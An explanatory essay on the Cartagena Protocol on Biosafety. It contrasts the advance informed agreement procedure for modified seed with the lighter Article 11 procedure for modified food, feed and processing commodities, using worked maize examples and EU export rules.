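# The Cartagena Protocol's separate procedure for modified food, feed and processing commodities, and whether AI rules need a similar split

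## What the Cartagena Protocol covers and why a cargo of grain can count as living

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety is an international treaty on the movement of living modified organisms (LMOs) between countries. An LMO is, roughly, a plant, animal or microbe whose genes someone has altered in a laboratory, or a descendant that still carries the alteration. The usual example in trade is grain. The same kernels of modified maize can be milled, fed to pigs or planted, and they count as living because many of them will grow if planted. The treaty has one procedure for organisms meant for planting and a lighter one for those meant for food, feed or processing, so the rules for a cargo depend on its intended use.

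### How a maize plant comes to be modified

Farmers have always changed their crops by keeping seed from the best plants, and breeders do it by deliberate crosses, mostly within one species or between near relatives. Genetic modification, which dates from the 1970s, does not require crossing. *An Explanatory Guide to the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety*, a commentary by Mackenzie, Burhenne-Guilmin and colleagues that the conservation union IUCN published in 2003, describes the usual sequence. Laboratory workers take a gene for a useful trait, such as tolerance of a weedkiller, from any organism that has it. They copy the gene and join it to control sequences that make it work in its new host. They then put the resulting gene construct into plant cells, either by firing in tiny metal particles coated with it or by using a bacterium that naturally inserts DNA into plants. The construct usually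 lands at a random place in the plant's own DNA. The workers grow a whole plant from a cell that has taken up the construct, and the gene can then pass to the plant's seed like any other.

The kernels in the ship's hold therefore inherited their new gene from a plant that someone modified generations earlier, and they can pass it on.

When the guide appeared, almost all modified crops were soybeans, maize, oilseed rape or cotton. In 2001, weedkiller-tolerant varieties covered 77% of the modified area, varieties that make their own insecticide (the Bt toxin) covered 15%, and varieties with both traits covered the remaining 8%. Most of the harvest was used as animal feed.

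### The definitions, and where they cut

Article 3 of the *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity* (Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity, 2000) defines a living modified organism as a living organism with "a novel combination of genetic material" obtained through modern biotechnology. A living organism is anything biological that is "capable of transferring or replicating genetic material". Viruses, viroids (small infectious loops of RNA that attack plants) and sterile organisms all count. Modern biotechnology means either in vitro nucleic acid techniques, which work on DNA or RNA outside the organism, or the fusion of cells from different taxonomic families. The technique must also overcome natural barriers to reproduction or recombination and must not be one used in traditional breeding.

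Whether an organism counts as "modified" depends on how it came about. Mackenzie and colleagues read the Protocol as applying regardless of whether the same combination of genes could have arisen in nature. A change to a single nucleotide, one letter of the DNA, can be novel enough. If a breeder moves the new gene into another variety by ordinary crossing, the plants that inherit it are also living modified organisms.

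A maize kernel in a ship's hold is dry and dormant, but it counts as "living" because the cells of its embryo will start copying their DNA and dividing if the kernel gets wet and warm. The definition requires only this capacity, so grain from modified crops meets it even when everyone involved regards the grain as food. Article 3 also names viruses and sterile organisms, whose status might otherwise be arguable. A virus cannot copy its own genes, but it can insert them into a cell that will, and the drafters included the word "transferring" to cover it. A sterile plant sets no viable seed, but it copies its DNA as it grows, and growers can often multiply it from cuttings or tubers, as they do with bananas and potatoes.

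Sorted by these definitions, and supposing that each item comes from a modified organism, ordinary goods fall out as follows.

| Goods | Living modified organism? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Whole maize grain, raw soybeans | Yes | Each kernel or bean is a seed that can sprout |
| Fresh tomatoes | Yes | The fruit holds living cells and seeds |
| Live fish | Yes | Their cells copy DNA, and fertile fish can breed |
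| Viruses | Yes | They transfer genes into cells that copy them |
| Bare DNA in a tube | No | Negotiators agreed to leave it out |
| Maize flour | No | Milling leaves no kernel that can grow |
| Soybean oil | No | Nothing in it can copy or transfer genes |
| Maize starch | No | Same reason as oil |

The starch row is an inference from the wording of Article 3. The guide names the flour and the oil as products of modified crops. It says that after long discussion the negotiators did not generally include such products, which they called "products thereof", in the Protocol.

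Flour can still contain the inserted gene, and the drafters knew this. Article 20 refers to processed materials that contain "detectable novel combinations of replicable genetic material" and asks Parties to share risk information about them where relevant. Two of the treaty's annexes also mention such materials in connection with risk assessment. So a bag of maize flour may contain a modified sequence that a laboratory can detect and still fall outside the definition of an LMO. The DNA in the flour is replicable in the sense that something else could copy it, whereas a kernel can copy its own DNA. The treaty's line between the two rests on agreement as well as logic, since somebody could put bare DNA into a cell and make an LMO that way.

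Drawing the line at living things makes sense given the treaty's purpose. Most of the worries about modified organisms and biological diversity that Mackenzie and colleagues list are about spread. The organism may disperse and outcompete wild plants, or cross-pollinate with relatives and pass the new gene to them. Some critics compare the risk to that of invasive foreign species. Kernels spilled from a sack at the roadside may grow, flower and shed pollen, and there may be more of them the next year, whereas spilled flour will rot.

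The distinction between living grain and flour is the wrong one for anyone worried mainly about eating the maize. An allergen in the kernel may well be in the flour too, and a consumer who wants one checked would presumably want both checked. The Protocol leaves food safety largely to others. Countries can regulate flour and oil as they like under national food law, and the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the joint body of the UN's food and health agencies that writes food standards, set up a task force on foods derived from biotechnology in 1999.

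### Scope, objective and precaution

Under Article 4, the Protocol applies to the "transboundary movement, transit, handling and use" of all LMOs that may harm the conservation or sustainable use of biological diversity, "taking also into account risks to human health". Article 3 defines transboundary movement as the movement of an LMO from one Party (a state, or the European Union, that the Protocol binds) to another. The term also includes movement between Parties and non-Parties, but only in the articles on accidental movements and on dealings with non-Parties.

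Later articles make exceptions to the word "all" in Article 4. The Protocol does not govern the movement of LMOs that are medicines for people, chiefly modified vaccines, where another international agreement or organisation deals with them. It does cover commodity grain, organisms passing through a country and organisms on their way to a closed laboratory, but exempts them from its strictest procedure. Mackenzie and colleagues call this "innovative mathematics" because governments that wanted broad coverage could point to Article 4, and those that wanted narrow coverage could point to the exceptions.

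The Protocol's clause on human health can be read in two ways, and the difference matters for a cargo of food. On one reading, a government considers a health risk under the Protocol only if the risk follows from an effect on biological diversity. On the other, health counts separately, so a change in the allergens in a plant's pollen, or the effect of eating the grain, is relevant even if no wild species suffers. Mackenzie and colleagues find support for both readings in the wording and conclude that each Party has some latitude, at least until the Parties adopt a common interpretation. The wording was a compromise between some delegations, which thought other bodies already dealt with direct effects on health, and many others, particularly developing countries, which wanted health to weigh as much as biodiversity.

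The Protocol's objective under Article 1 is to contribute to "an adequate level of protection" in the safe transfer, handling and use of LMOs, particularly their movement across borders. It is tied to the precautionary approach in Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the 1992 UN conference on environment and development. Under Principle 15, if there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a state should not use the lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to put off cost-effective measures against it.

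Whether to put precaution into the treaty's operative articles was contested. Opponents argued that the Protocol was already a precautionary instrument, since nobody had proved any specific damage from LMOs, and they feared that importing countries would use precaution as cover for protectionism. Supporters replied that the organisms were new and that many countries, especially developing ones, had little experience of them, so some uncertainty would remain even after a proper risk assessment. The supporters largely got their way. Under nearly identical wording in both procedures, the strict one and the lighter one for commodities, a lack of scientific certainty about the extent of possible harm does not prevent a Party from taking a decision on import in order to avoid or minimise that harm. A government may therefore refuse or restrict a cargo, though it is not obliged to, and it has the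 same freedom to act when it is unsure about commodity grain as when it is unsure about seed.

### Members, and the two procedures

The Protocol supplements the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity, and only Parties to the Convention can join it. It is named after Cartagena, Colombia, where governments tried and failed to finish it in February 1999. They adopted it in Montreal on 29 January 2000, and it entered into force on 11 September 2003, ninety days after the fiftieth ratification. The Convention Secretariat's *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety Ratification List* (2026), dated 6 July, shows 173 Parties, including the European Union. The most recent to join was Sierra Leone, in 2020.

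Several countries important to the grain trade have not joined the protocol. The Biosafety Clearing-House's *Parties to the Cartagena Protocol and its Supplementary Protocol on Liability and Redress* lists the United States, Canada, Argentina, Australia and Russia among the non-members; Canada and Argentina signed but never ratified. According to Mackenzie and colleagues, the United States, Argentina and Canada together had 96% of the world's area of modified crops in 2001. That share will have changed since, but it gives an idea of which countries were selling modified crops when the treaty was new.

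If the maize in the example is shipped from the United States to Mexico, the voyage is not a transboundary movement in the ordinary sense of Article 3, because only Mexico is a Party to the Protocol. Article 24 requires only that such trade be consistent with the Protocol's objective, and it lets the two governments make their own arrangements. Mexico can still apply its own import law to the cargo.

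Article 20 sets up the Biosafety Clearing-House, an online exchange where Parties post their biosafety laws, their decisions on particular organisms and summaries of their risk assessments. For commodity grain, it is also the main way one country learns that another has approved a modified crop that may arrive at its ports.

Article 7 separates the two procedures. Before the first shipment of a living modified organism (LMO) for "intentional introduction into the environment", such as seed for sowing or fish for release, the Party of import is entitled to advance informed agreement, which means it is notified beforehand and makes its own decision. An LMO for direct use as food or feed, or for processing, falls under the separate, lighter procedure in Article 11. The United Nations Environment Programme's training module *An introduction to the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety* (2023) gives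 the example of bulk shipments of modified maize and soybeans that are not for use as seeds.

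## Advance informed agreement for organisms that will be released

Suppose a seed company in Brazil wants to sell insecticide-producing modified maize seed to farmers in another country, where nobody has grown it. Both countries are Parties. Because the seed is for sowing, the first shipment needs advance informed agreement (AIA) under Article 7(1). Seed for a small field trial or modified microbes for outdoor use would need it too. Organisms bound for a closed laboratory are exempt only if the work there meets the importing country's standards.

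### The notification

Under Article 8, the Party of export must notify the importing country in writing or require the exporter to do so. *The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety*, the Convention on Biological Diversity's record of the negotiations (2003), shows that delegations argued for several sessions over who should give notice. Canada wanted the importer to notify its own government, while many others wanted the duty to fall on the exporter or the exporting state. The final text puts the legal duty on the exporting state, although Mackenzie and colleagues expect that a private company will usually send the notification. The exporting state must also have a law requiring the company's information to be accurate. This helps the importing country, which may have little power over a foreign company.

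The notification goes to the importing country's competent national authority, the office that each Party designates for the Protocol's administrative work. It must contain at least the fifteen items of information listed in Annex I. The company gives its own and the importer's contact details, the quantity of seed, the intended use and any known shipping dates. Most of the items are biological. The company describes the parent plant, the organism that supplied the new gene, the inserted DNA, the modification technique and the resulting traits. It also describes the habitats where the plant might persist and names the crop's centres of origin, if known (for maize, Mexico).

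The company must attach an existing risk assessment report and suggest methods for safe handling and disposal. It must state whether the exporting country has approved, restricted or banned the organism, the reasons for any ban, and the result of any notifications it sent to other states. An importing country can therefore learn from the notification that another government has already refused the maize. Under Article 21, the company can ask for information to be kept confidential, but not its name, the general description of the organism, the summary of the risk assessment or the emergency plans.

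### Acknowledgement and the choice of procedure

The importing country has 90 days to acknowledge the notification in writing. If the notification for the maize seed arrives on 1 March 2027, the country must reply by 30 May. In its reply, it gives the date of receipt, indicates whether the notification appears complete, and tells the company whether the case will follow Article 10 of the Protocol or the country's own law.

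Several developed countries that already had biosafety laws insisted on the option of using their own domestic procedures. A domestic procedure must be "consistent with this Protocol", which Mackenzie and colleagues take to mean, among other things, that it includes a scientific risk assessment, a predictable time limit and some way to review decisions. The Protocol does not set up a specific body to check this. A company that offers the same seed to five countries may therefore face a somewhat different procedure in each.

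Article 10(2) requires the importing country to tell the company, within the same 90 days, whether the company must wait for written consent before shipping or may ship without it after at least 90 days.

### The decision

If written consent is necessary, the importing country has 270 days to decide. The count starts when the notification arrives, so a slow acknowledgement uses up time for the decision. For the maize seed, day 270 is 26 November 2027. By then the country must send the company and the Biosafety Clearing-House one of four responses:

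- approval, with or without conditions;
- prohibition;
- a request for further information;
- notice that it is extending the period by a defined length of time.

The importing country must give reasons for its decision unless it approves the import unconditionally. The reasons matter to a company that wants to challenge the decision in the country's courts or ask for a review.

Days spent waiting for further information do not count towards the 270 days. If the authority asks on 1 July how far the maize pollen travels, and the company answers 60 days later, on 30 August, the deadline moves to 25 January 2028.

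| Date | Event | Days since receipt | Days that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | Notification arrives | 0 | 0 |
| 30 May 2027 | Last day to acknowledge | 90 | 90 |
| 26 November 2027 | Last day to decide, if nothing stops the clock | 270 | 270 |
| 25 January 2028 | Last day to decide after a 60-day wait for information | 330 | 270 |

The deadline is less strict than the table suggests. Notice of an extension is one of the four permitted responses, so a country can meet its obligation on 26 November by writing that it needs until the end of March. Mackenzie and colleagues point out that it cannot postpone the decision indefinitely, because it has to state how much extra time it needs. However, Article 10 sets no maximum.

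The length of the period was a compromise. According to the Convention on Biological Diversity's record, Norway proposed 90 days early on, and many developing countries opposed any time limit because they doubted they had the capacity to meet one. By the last working session before the Cartagena talks broke down, delegations were choosing between 180 days, 270 days and "a reasonable period of time". The chair's text set the period at 270 days.

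An approval under Article 10 covers the import of the seed. Depending on its domestic law, the importing country may require a separate permit for a field trial or commercial growing.

### Risk assessment and uncertainty

Under Article 15, the importing country must ensure that a scientifically sound risk assessment is carried out before it decides. It may require the exporter to do the assessment and the notifier to pay for it. This helps a country with few specialists, but much of the evidence then comes from the company that wants to sell the seed. The assessment must also consider other available scientific evidence.

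Under Annex III, the assessor identifies new characteristics of the organism that might harm biological diversity where it is likely to live, then estimates how likely and how serious the harm would be. From these estimates the assessor judges the overall risk and recommends whether it is acceptable or manageable. For the insecticidal maize, the assessor would ask, for example, whether the toxin kills insects other than the pest and whether pollen carries the new gene into local varieties. The assessor compares these risks with those of unmodified maize in the same environment, since ordinary maize also sheds pollen. Under Article 26, the country may also consider socio-economic effects that arise from the organism's impact on biological diversity, provided the country respects its other international obligations.

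Article 10(6), the precautionary provision for AIA, lets the country refuse the seed or attach conditions even when the assessor cannot tell how large the harm might be. Mackenzie and colleagues think the paragraph also bears on cases where there is too little information to assess the risk at all. Under Annex III, however, a lack of knowledge or consensus does not necessarily indicate any particular level of risk, including an acceptable one.

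Negotiators did not settle this paragraph until almost the end of the talks. An earlier draft provided only that a lack of full certainty or scientific consensus would not stop a country from prohibiting an import. The Miami Group, a negotiating bloc of Argentina, Australia, Canada, Chile, Uruguay and the United States, wanted to delete the paragraph, arguing that it was superfluous and departed from the wording of Principle 15. The group repeated its position on 27 January 2000. The next day, delegations compromised by replacing the reference to a ban with "taking a decision, as appropriate".

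### Review

Article 12 lets the importing country change its decision at any time if new scientific information on possible harm appears. It must tell the earlier notifiers and the Clearing-House within 30 days and give its reasons. If the country approves the maize in November 2027 and a field study in 2029 finds that the toxin harms a native butterfly, it may withdraw its approval.

The company or the exporting state may also ask for a review, and the importing country has 90 days to answer with reasons. The request must be based on a change in circumstances that could affect the risk assessment or on additional scientific or technical information. A company cannot use Article 12 merely because it thinks the country misjudged the old evidence. Negotiators discussed allowing requests when there was reasonable evidence that the decision lacked a scientific basis, but they did not agree on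 it. A company refused under Article 10(6) therefore has limited options, although it can come back with the missing data.

### Why silence is not consent

Under Articles 9(4) and 10(5), a country does not consent by failing to acknowledge a notification or to announce a decision in time. If the company has heard nothing by 27 November 2027, the Protocol does not authorise it to ship the seed. The United States had proposed treating a country's silence as consent after a specified period, but most developing countries objected. Under the American rule, a ministry with few biologists could have ended up approving imports because it had not worked through its backlog of notifications.

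Under Article 10(2), the importing country can let a shipment go ahead without a further letter, but it has to tell the company so in writing beforehand, and that earlier letter is the permission.

It is less clear whether silence amounts to a refusal, because the Protocol never expressly bans a shipment for release that lacks written consent. Mackenzie and colleagues note that the parallel clause on commodities rules out both implied consent and implied refusal, while the AIA clauses rule out only implied consent. One could therefore argue that silence under AIA counts as refusal. The Protocol also does not make clear whether a movement begins when the seed leaves Brazil or when it reaches the other country, and it does not explicitly oblige the exporting state to hold the seed back. The commentators advise countries to require explicit consent in their own law.

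A country that does not respond within 270 days appears to breach its duty to do so. The committee that prepared for the first meeting of the Parties recommended letting such a country ask the Secretariat for help from a roster of experts.

### What counts as the first movement

AIA covers only the first movement of an organism into a country. Switzerland proposed this at the first negotiating session, with support from New Zealand and the United States, and suggested that a simple notification would be enough for later shipments. Most developing countries wanted AIA for every shipment. On 17 February 1999, delegations agreed to limit it to the first movement.

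Requiring the procedure only for the first shipment makes some sense. Farmers can multiply seed, so the organism may persist once the first consignment is planted, and later shipments of the same maize add less new risk. But the argument weakens if later shipments are much larger or go to a region where wild relatives of the crop grow.

Suppose the importing country approves the Brazilian seed in 2027, and in 2029 a South African company offers seed of the same modified maize. Article 3 defines a transboundary movement as one "from one Party to another Party". If "one Party" means a particular exporting country, the South African shipment is a first movement and needs its own AIA. If Article 7(1) concerns the organism's first arrival from anywhere, the 2027 approval already covers the shipment. Mackenzie and colleagues find more support for the second reading in the plain wording of Article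 7(1). But they note that the authority must then know that the South African maize is the same organism. It needs notice of the shipment and a reliable way to identify the maize.

A careful country can avoid most of this dispute. Article 10(3) requires an approval to specify how it applies to later imports of the same organism, so the country could use the 2027 approval to require notice of every later consignment, whatever its origin. Article 12(4) also lets the country require a new risk assessment for later imports, even if the original approval did not reserve that right.

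If adequate safety measures are in place, a country can also relax AIA under Article 13 by exempting particular organisms or letting a shipment travel at the same time as the notification. Under Article 7(4), the Parties together may exempt organisms they judge unlikely to harm biological diversity.

### Older consent procedures for waste and chemicals

Mackenzie and colleagues describe AIA as loosely based on the prior informed consent procedures in the Basel Convention, on hazardous waste, and the Rotterdam Convention, on chemicals in international trade. All three share the idea that a government should know what is coming and have a say before it arrives.

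AIA leaves countries considerable freedom to use their own procedures instead. It also requires less of exporters than the Basel Convention does in one respect. The Basel rules require arrangements for the environmentally sound management of hazardous waste in the importing state before the waste moves. The Cartagena Protocol does not expressly require anyone on the exporting side to confirm that an organism will be used only for its stated purpose after import. The importing country has to control that use itself, through domestic law and the conditions it attaches to its approval.

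### How often countries have used it

The Protocol's official reviews give no clear figure for how often advance informed agreement (AIA) has been used. In May 2008, when the first review was due, the Parties concluded that they had too little operational experience for an effective assessment, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Analysis of Information on the Status of Implementation of the Protocol*. The indicators for the current review, listed in the Convention's *Fifth assessment and review of the effectiveness of the Cartagena Protocol*, include the share of Parties that carry out risk assessments where the Protocol requires them and the share of decisions in the Clearing-House that come with a risk assessment report. None of the indicators counts AIA notifications or the decisions that follow.

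Counting decisions in the Clearing-House would not give the answer either, because countries that chose their domestic procedure post their decisions there too. National reports are incomplete. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Analysis of Information Contained in the Third National Reports* (2016) counts reports from 124 of 170 Parties. For the fifth round, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Report of the Compliance Committee under the Cartagena Protocol* (2026) counts 135, or 78% of Parties. Formal notifications under Article 8 may be rarer than imports of modified seed, since the article binds only exporting states that have joined the Protocol, and the United States, Canada and Argentina have not.

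According to the Compliance Committee's report, in June 2026 thirteen Parties, including Algeria and Saudi Arabia, had still not provided information on their competent national authority. A company exporting modified maize seed to either country would not find in the Clearing-House which office should receive its notification, the first step in the procedure.

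## The Article 11 procedure for food, feed and processing commodities

Under advance informed agreement (AIA), the exporting side must notify the importing country in writing before the first shipment of seed. The Protocol requires no such notice for grain that people or animals will eat. Under Article 11, a country that approves a modified crop for use at home announces the approval to the other Parties through the Biosafety Clearing-House, and each can decide whether to control imports. On its website, the Biosafety Clearing-House calls AIA "bilateral" and the Article 11 procedure "essentially a multilateral information exchange mechanism".

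Article 11 applies to living modified organisms (LMOs) for "direct use as food or feed, or for processing". The negotiators argued mainly about bulk commodities, but Mackenzie and colleagues note that the article also covers modified fruit and vegetables, and organisms that factories use to make plastics or oils. They think the word "direct" excludes any intermediate use in the importing country. If they are right, a trader who imports maize, has a farmer sow it and sells the harvest as feed cannot rely on Article 11 for the original shipment.

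### What the approving country has to post

Paragraph 1 of the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Article 11. Procedure for Living Modified Organisms Intended for Direct Use* requires a Party to inform the others within 15 days of making a "final decision regarding domestic use" of an organism that may be exported for food, feed or processing. If Brazil approves an insecticide-producing maize for commercial growing on 3 May 2027, it must post the information by 18 May, even if no trader plans to export the maize.

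The Protocol requires no further notice when a shipment leaves, so a country that first buys the maize in 2031 has to find a posting from four years earlier. Mackenzie and colleagues therefore say the importing country is responsible for checking the Clearing-House for new organisms that may enter trade.

The Biosafety Clearing-House user manual page *LMOs intended for direct use as food or feed, or for processing* gives the example of a country that lets farmers grow a modified cassava developed domestically. If traders may export the cassava as food, the country must post its decision within 15 days. Exports of the same cassava for planting fall under AIA. Farmers plant pieces of cassava stem and people eat the root, so a port inspector could usually tell the two kinds of shipment apart. This is harder with maize, because the same kernel can be eaten or planted.

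The posting must contain at least the eleven items in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Annex II. Information Required Concerning Living Modified Organisms Intended for Direct Use*. The approving country names the applicant, the responsible authority and the organism, and gives the organism's unique identification code if it has one. It describes the parent plant, the habitats where the plant might persist, the donor of the new gene, the modification and the resulting traits. It also lists the approved uses, attaches a risk assessment report and, where appropriate, suggests methods for safe handling, transport and disposal.

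Most of this would also appear in an AIA notification. But Annex II has no entry for an importer, a quantity or a shipping date, since there may be no shipment yet. It also has no entry for other governments' decisions about the organism. An official in an importing country can learn from the posting what the Brazilian maize is, but not whether any is being shipped there.

The risk assessment report is also limited, because Brazil's regulators will normally have assessed the maize for Brazilian fields, and regulators in a country where wild relatives of maize grow would have further questions. Paragraph 3 lets any Party request additional information from the authority that made the decision, but sets no deadline for a reply. Under paragraph 2, the approving country must have a law requiring the applicant's information to be accurate. The Protocol does not define "applicant", but Mackenzie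 and colleagues presume it means whoever applied for domestic approval, usually a seed company.

Article 11 does not require a country to post decisions on field trials to the Clearing-House, such as approval to grow the maize on a few test plots. If the company sends seed abroad for a trial, AIA will normally apply. However, UNEP's *Decisions and Declarations*, a reference sheet for officials who use the Clearing-House, lists a separate category for field-trial decisions. This category is based on a later decision by the Parties and applies whether or not anyone will ever trade the organism.

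Some governments had poor internet access when the Protocol was new. A Party that tells the Secretariat in advance that it cannot use the Clearing-House is entitled to a written copy of each posting. Mackenzie and colleagues suggest that countries with unreliable access should also ask for written copies, because the Protocol provides no second notice to a country that misses a posting.

### Deciding under the importing country's own law

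Paragraph 4 lets a Party decide on imports of commodity LMOs under its own laws and approval procedures. Those laws can require an importer to give notice, pay for a risk assessment and wait for explicit approval. A country can therefore treat grain much as the Protocol treats seed, but it has to set up the procedure itself, and it may choose not to.

The domestic framework must be "consistent with the objective of this Protocol". For seed, Article 9(3) requires it to be "consistent with this Protocol". Mackenzie and colleagues think the seed wording limits a country more, although the Protocol defines neither phrase.

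To be consistent with the Protocol's objective, a law on grain would have to meet the aims of Article 1. Mackenzie and colleagues expect it to address harm to biological diversity, risks to human health, an adequate level of protection, and precaution. They would expect a law on seed to address these too, and to include the main features of the AIA procedure, public consultation and protection for confidential information.

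If a biosafety law gave the ministry no deadline, a company that wanted to sell seed could argue that the law was inconsistent with the Protocol, because AIA depends on a predictable timetable. A company with a cargo of feed maize would have a weaker case, because nothing in Article 1 concerns timetables. It might still have an argument under World Trade Organization agreements, which continue to apply to countries that belong to them.

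The procedure for grain is lighter mainly for exporters. The importing country has at least as much freedom to regulate grain as to regulate seed, and more freedom over procedure.

Paragraph 5 requires each Party to post any laws, regulations and guidelines that apply to commodity imports in the Clearing-House. The Protocol does not specify the language or format. According to the Convention on Biological Diversity, in June 2026 the Compliance Committee listed seven Parties, including Chad, Gabon and Paraguay, that had reported partial national measures but had posted none of them, or had posted only a framework developed with UN support. A trader who finds no law for Chad in the Clearing-House cannot tell whether Chad has no rules on grain or has not uploaded them.

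### Declarations by countries without a law

Many countries had no biosafety law when they joined the Protocol. Paragraph 6 therefore covers developing countries and countries with economies in transition, such as former communist states, that have no domestic framework for commodity LMOs. Such a country can declare through the Clearing-House that, before the first import, it will make a decision based on a risk assessment under Annex III, within a predictable period of at most 270 days.

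UNEP's reference sheet distinguishes a country's declaration of how it will handle commodity imports from its later decision about a particular organism. Mackenzie and colleagues advise a country without a relevant law to consider making the declaration as soon as the Protocol enters into force for it, and to name the authority that should receive notice of a proposed import. Otherwise, an exporter willing to give notice may not know where to send it.

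It is unclear which countries count as having no framework. Most have at least some plant quarantine rules, which one could argue are a "domestic regulatory framework" that rules out a declaration. Mackenzie and colleagues prefer the view that a country may make a declaration unless it has a comprehensive framework for commodity LMOs. This seems right, since a rule against weevils in grain gives officials no way to assess a new gene.

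The declaration procedure has several practical gaps, the most basic being that Article 11 does not say when the 270 days begin. Under AIA they run from the day the notification arrives, but Article 11 does not require anyone to notify the importing country. The period might start when Brazil posts its approval, when a trader applies to import, or when the authority has enough information to begin. If Brazil posts on 18 May 2027 and a trader applies on 1 September, the period ends on 12 February 2028 if counted from the posting and on 28 May if counted from the application. A country can avoid the problem by stating its own starting point in the declaration.

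Paragraph 6 also omits the extensions available under AIA. If the importing country asks the company how long spilled kernels survive in its climate, and the company takes 60 days to reply, the paragraph does not exclude those days from the deadline. The country cannot extend the deadline by announcing a new date either. This less flexible deadline applies to countries that may have fewer specialists than those with a full biosafety law.

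The risk assessment may not fit the purpose well either. Annex III deals mainly with what an organism might do in the environment. It can help an official assess whether maize spilled at a port could cross with local varieties, but the official would need more guidance to assess whether the maize is safe to eat. Mackenzie and colleagues point to the principles of the Codex Alimentarius Commission as a possible supplement. Article 11 also has no rule on who pays for the assessment, whereas under the AIA procedure the importing country can charge the notifier.

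Finally, paragraph 6 covers an organism "on which information has been provided under paragraph 1". Only Parties have a duty to provide that information, and the United States and other large grain exporters are not Parties. If no Party has approved a particular American maize, one could argue that a declaration does not cover it. Non-Parties do post material voluntarily, but it is doubtful whether this counts as information under paragraph 1. A country that wants to be sure of covering American grain is therefore safer with a law than with a declaration.

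### When a declaring country does not answer

Under paragraph 7, if a country has made a declaration and then fails to communicate its decision, its silence does not imply "consent or refusal" unless the country has specified otherwise. The AIA provisions lack the words "or refusal". Mackenzie and colleagues presume that the negotiators added them on purpose, but find their practical effect unclear.

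If an exporter's cargo has been waiting for 270 days, the importing country's silence therefore counts as neither consent nor refusal under the Protocol. The exporter would have to look to other rules, which might include a general food or customs law in the importing country or an export law in its own. The importing country's declaration may also settle the matter, because the words "unless otherwise specified" let a country announce in advance that its silence means refusal.

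If none of these exists, it is unclear what law the exporter would break by shipping. UNEP's sheet describes an illegal movement as one that contravenes a Party's domestic laws and regulations, and a country that relies on a declaration has, by definition, no domestic framework for commodity LMOs. The country could argue that it made the declaration "in exercise of its domestic jurisdiction", in the words of paragraph 6, so a shipment that defies the declaration contravenes a domestic measure. This argument is plausible, but a shipping company's lawyer might well advise that the risk is small. The port authorities could still turn the ship away if they had some other power to do so.

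The paragraph covers only decisions under a declaration. If a country has its own law on grain, that law determines whether silence counts as consent. A country with neither a law nor a declaration has not promised a decision, so it has no deadline. Mackenzie and colleagues recommend that countries adopt a law with a time limit and a clear rule on written consent, rather than rely on paragraphs 6 and 7.

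### Uncertainty and assistance

Paragraph 8 is the precautionary provision for commodities. It applies to decisions under the country's own law as well as those under a declaration. Mackenzie and colleagues report that the negotiators included it without further debate once they had agreed on the wording for seed.

With grain, the uncertainty is often about what happens after arrival. The authority may know from Brazil's posting how the maize behaves in a field, but not how many kernels fall from lorries between the port and the feed mill. Under paragraph 8, it may act before anyone has measured the spillage, for instance by refusing the cargo or requiring the importer to mill the grain at the port. It still needs some procedure for making the decision, because the paragraph does not give an import ministry any power that national law denies it.

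Under paragraph 9, a Party may indicate that it needs money or training to deal with commodity LMOs, and the Parties "shall cooperate" to meet the need. The paragraph does not specify whom the country should tell. Mackenzie and colleagues think the request should probably go through the Parties' meetings, the Protocol's financial mechanism, or direct arrangements with other governments. The roster of experts for AIA decisions does not, strictly speaking, extend to Article 11, although a country assessing grain is likely to need the same kind of help.

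### One maize approval and three importing countries

Brazil approves the insecticide-producing maize on 3 May 2027 and posts the Annex II information on 18 May. A Brazilian trader wants to sell it as chicken feed to three developing countries, all Parties to the Protocol. One has a law on modified grain, another has made a declaration under Article 11(6), and the third has neither.

The country with a law requires a permit before the first import of any modified grain. It has posted this law in the Clearing-House, where the trader can find it. The trader applies on 1 September. The authority downloads Brazil's risk assessment, asks Brazil for data on pollen, and in March 2028 grants a permit on the condition that lorries carrying the maize are covered. The law might allow the authority a year to decide, since the 270-day limit does not apply. If the authority never replies, the trader may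 not ship, because the law treats a missing permit as a refusal.

The country that has made a declaration has no such permit system, but it has named its environment ministry as the contact. The trader writes to the ministry on the same day, 1 September. The ministry must arrange a risk assessment under Annex III and decide within 270 days, although it and the trader may disagree about when that period began. The ministry may refuse the maize, for example in January 2028. If it never replies, the trader will have neither consent nor refusal by 28 May 2028, the later of the two possible deadlines. Whether the trader can ship then depends on the declaration's wording, other national laws and how much risk the trader and its insurer will accept.

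The country that has done nothing may not know that the maize exists, even though Brazil has posted all the information. Article 11 does not require the trader to notify anyone there or wait for an answer. Under that article, the trader can load the ship in June 2027, though ordinary rules on plant health and food safety still apply. The shipping documents may not help much, since they may state only that the cargo "may contain" LMOs.

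This country can still adopt a law or make a declaration later. A declaration would come late for this maize, and for any other modified grain that had already arrived, because paragraph 6 concerns a decision made before the first import.

Under AIA, the same three countries would all have received a notification before the first shipment of seed. The country with no law would have had the right to decide, and its silence would not have counted as consent. Under Article 11, the country that does nothing has the least protection, and may well have the fewest officials.

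### What European exporters have to do

Article 11 puts duties on governments that approve organisms, but it does not expressly require exporters to respect an importing country's decision. The European Union added that requirement in its own law, in the chapter of Regulation 1946/2003 on exports of genetically modified organisms to third countries.

The chapter repeats the 15-day rule for decisions by the European Commission or a member state. It goes a little further by requiring the EU to process requests for additional information from non-Parties as well as Parties. The chapter's main rules for exporters are in Article 10 of the Regulation.

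Suppose the EU has authorised the maize and a French company wants to ship it to the same three countries. EU law requires the company to respect the decision of the country with a law, whether that country has refused the maize or limited it to covered lorries. The same applies to decisions by non-Parties whose domestic frameworks are consistent with the Protocol's objective.

If a country has made a declaration, the company "shall not proceed with the first export" to it unless the Article 11(6) procedure has been completed. This gives the declaration legal force against a European exporter, which the Protocol leaves in doubt. But the wording differs slightly, because the Protocol refers to declarations about "a living modified organism", while the Regulation refers to a country that has declared it will decide before importing "a specific GMO". A company could try to argue that a general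 declaration covering all commodity LMOs does not name any specific organism. That reading would defeat much of the rule's purpose, and a court might reject it, but a country could remove the doubt by naming the organism, such as a particular maize.

It is less clear what happens if the declaring country stays silent for more than 270 days. The Regulation repeats that silence is neither consent nor refusal. On one reading, the company must keep waiting, because the procedure includes a risk assessment and a decision and neither has taken place. On another, the procedure ends with the deadline and the company may rely on the EU's authorisation. The first reading fits the ban on exporting better, because under the second the company would gain from the ministry's failure to reply.

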